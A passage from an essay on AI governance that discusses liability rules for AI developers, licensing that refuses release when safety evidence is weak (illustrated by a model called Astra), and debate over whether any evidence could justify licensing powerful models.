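Insurance also needs a rule about who pays. Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability might not work, might discourage open-source AI and might push AI companies into competing with their own customers. InfoCom reports that Amodei wants developers who follow the new safety rules to remain liable under ordinary law. Remaining liable would give them a reason to do more than the rules require, as long as victims could trace the harm and the developer could afford to pay.

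### Refusing when the evidence is weak

A regulator could refuse a licence whenever it could not tell whether a model was safe. The uncertainty would then count against the developer, who would have a strong reason to reduce it. This rule would have kept Astra off the market on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level.

Evidence over the next few weeks showed that the danger was real. OpenAI then argued that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough for release. A regulator who had been assessing what Astra could do would therefore have had to assess whether the safeguards would hold against people determined to defeat them. Amodei anticipated this problem in his November proposal, which, according to InfoCom, would allow the government to block training or use when a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

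The regulator would have to publish in advance what evidence would be enough for a licence. Otherwise a developer could do everything in its power and still not know how to get one, which was the Cato Institute's complaint about the summer of 2026.

There may be no evidence that would be enough to justify a licence. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on the choices developers and governments make. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's models, but objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks acceptable. If Mowshowitz's doubts are justified for more powerful models, an honest regulator would have to refuse every application, and licensing would amount to a ban.

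Congressman Casar and Senator Sanders would rather have Congress ban superintelligence openly, as the British Parliament banned keeping embryos beyond 14 days.
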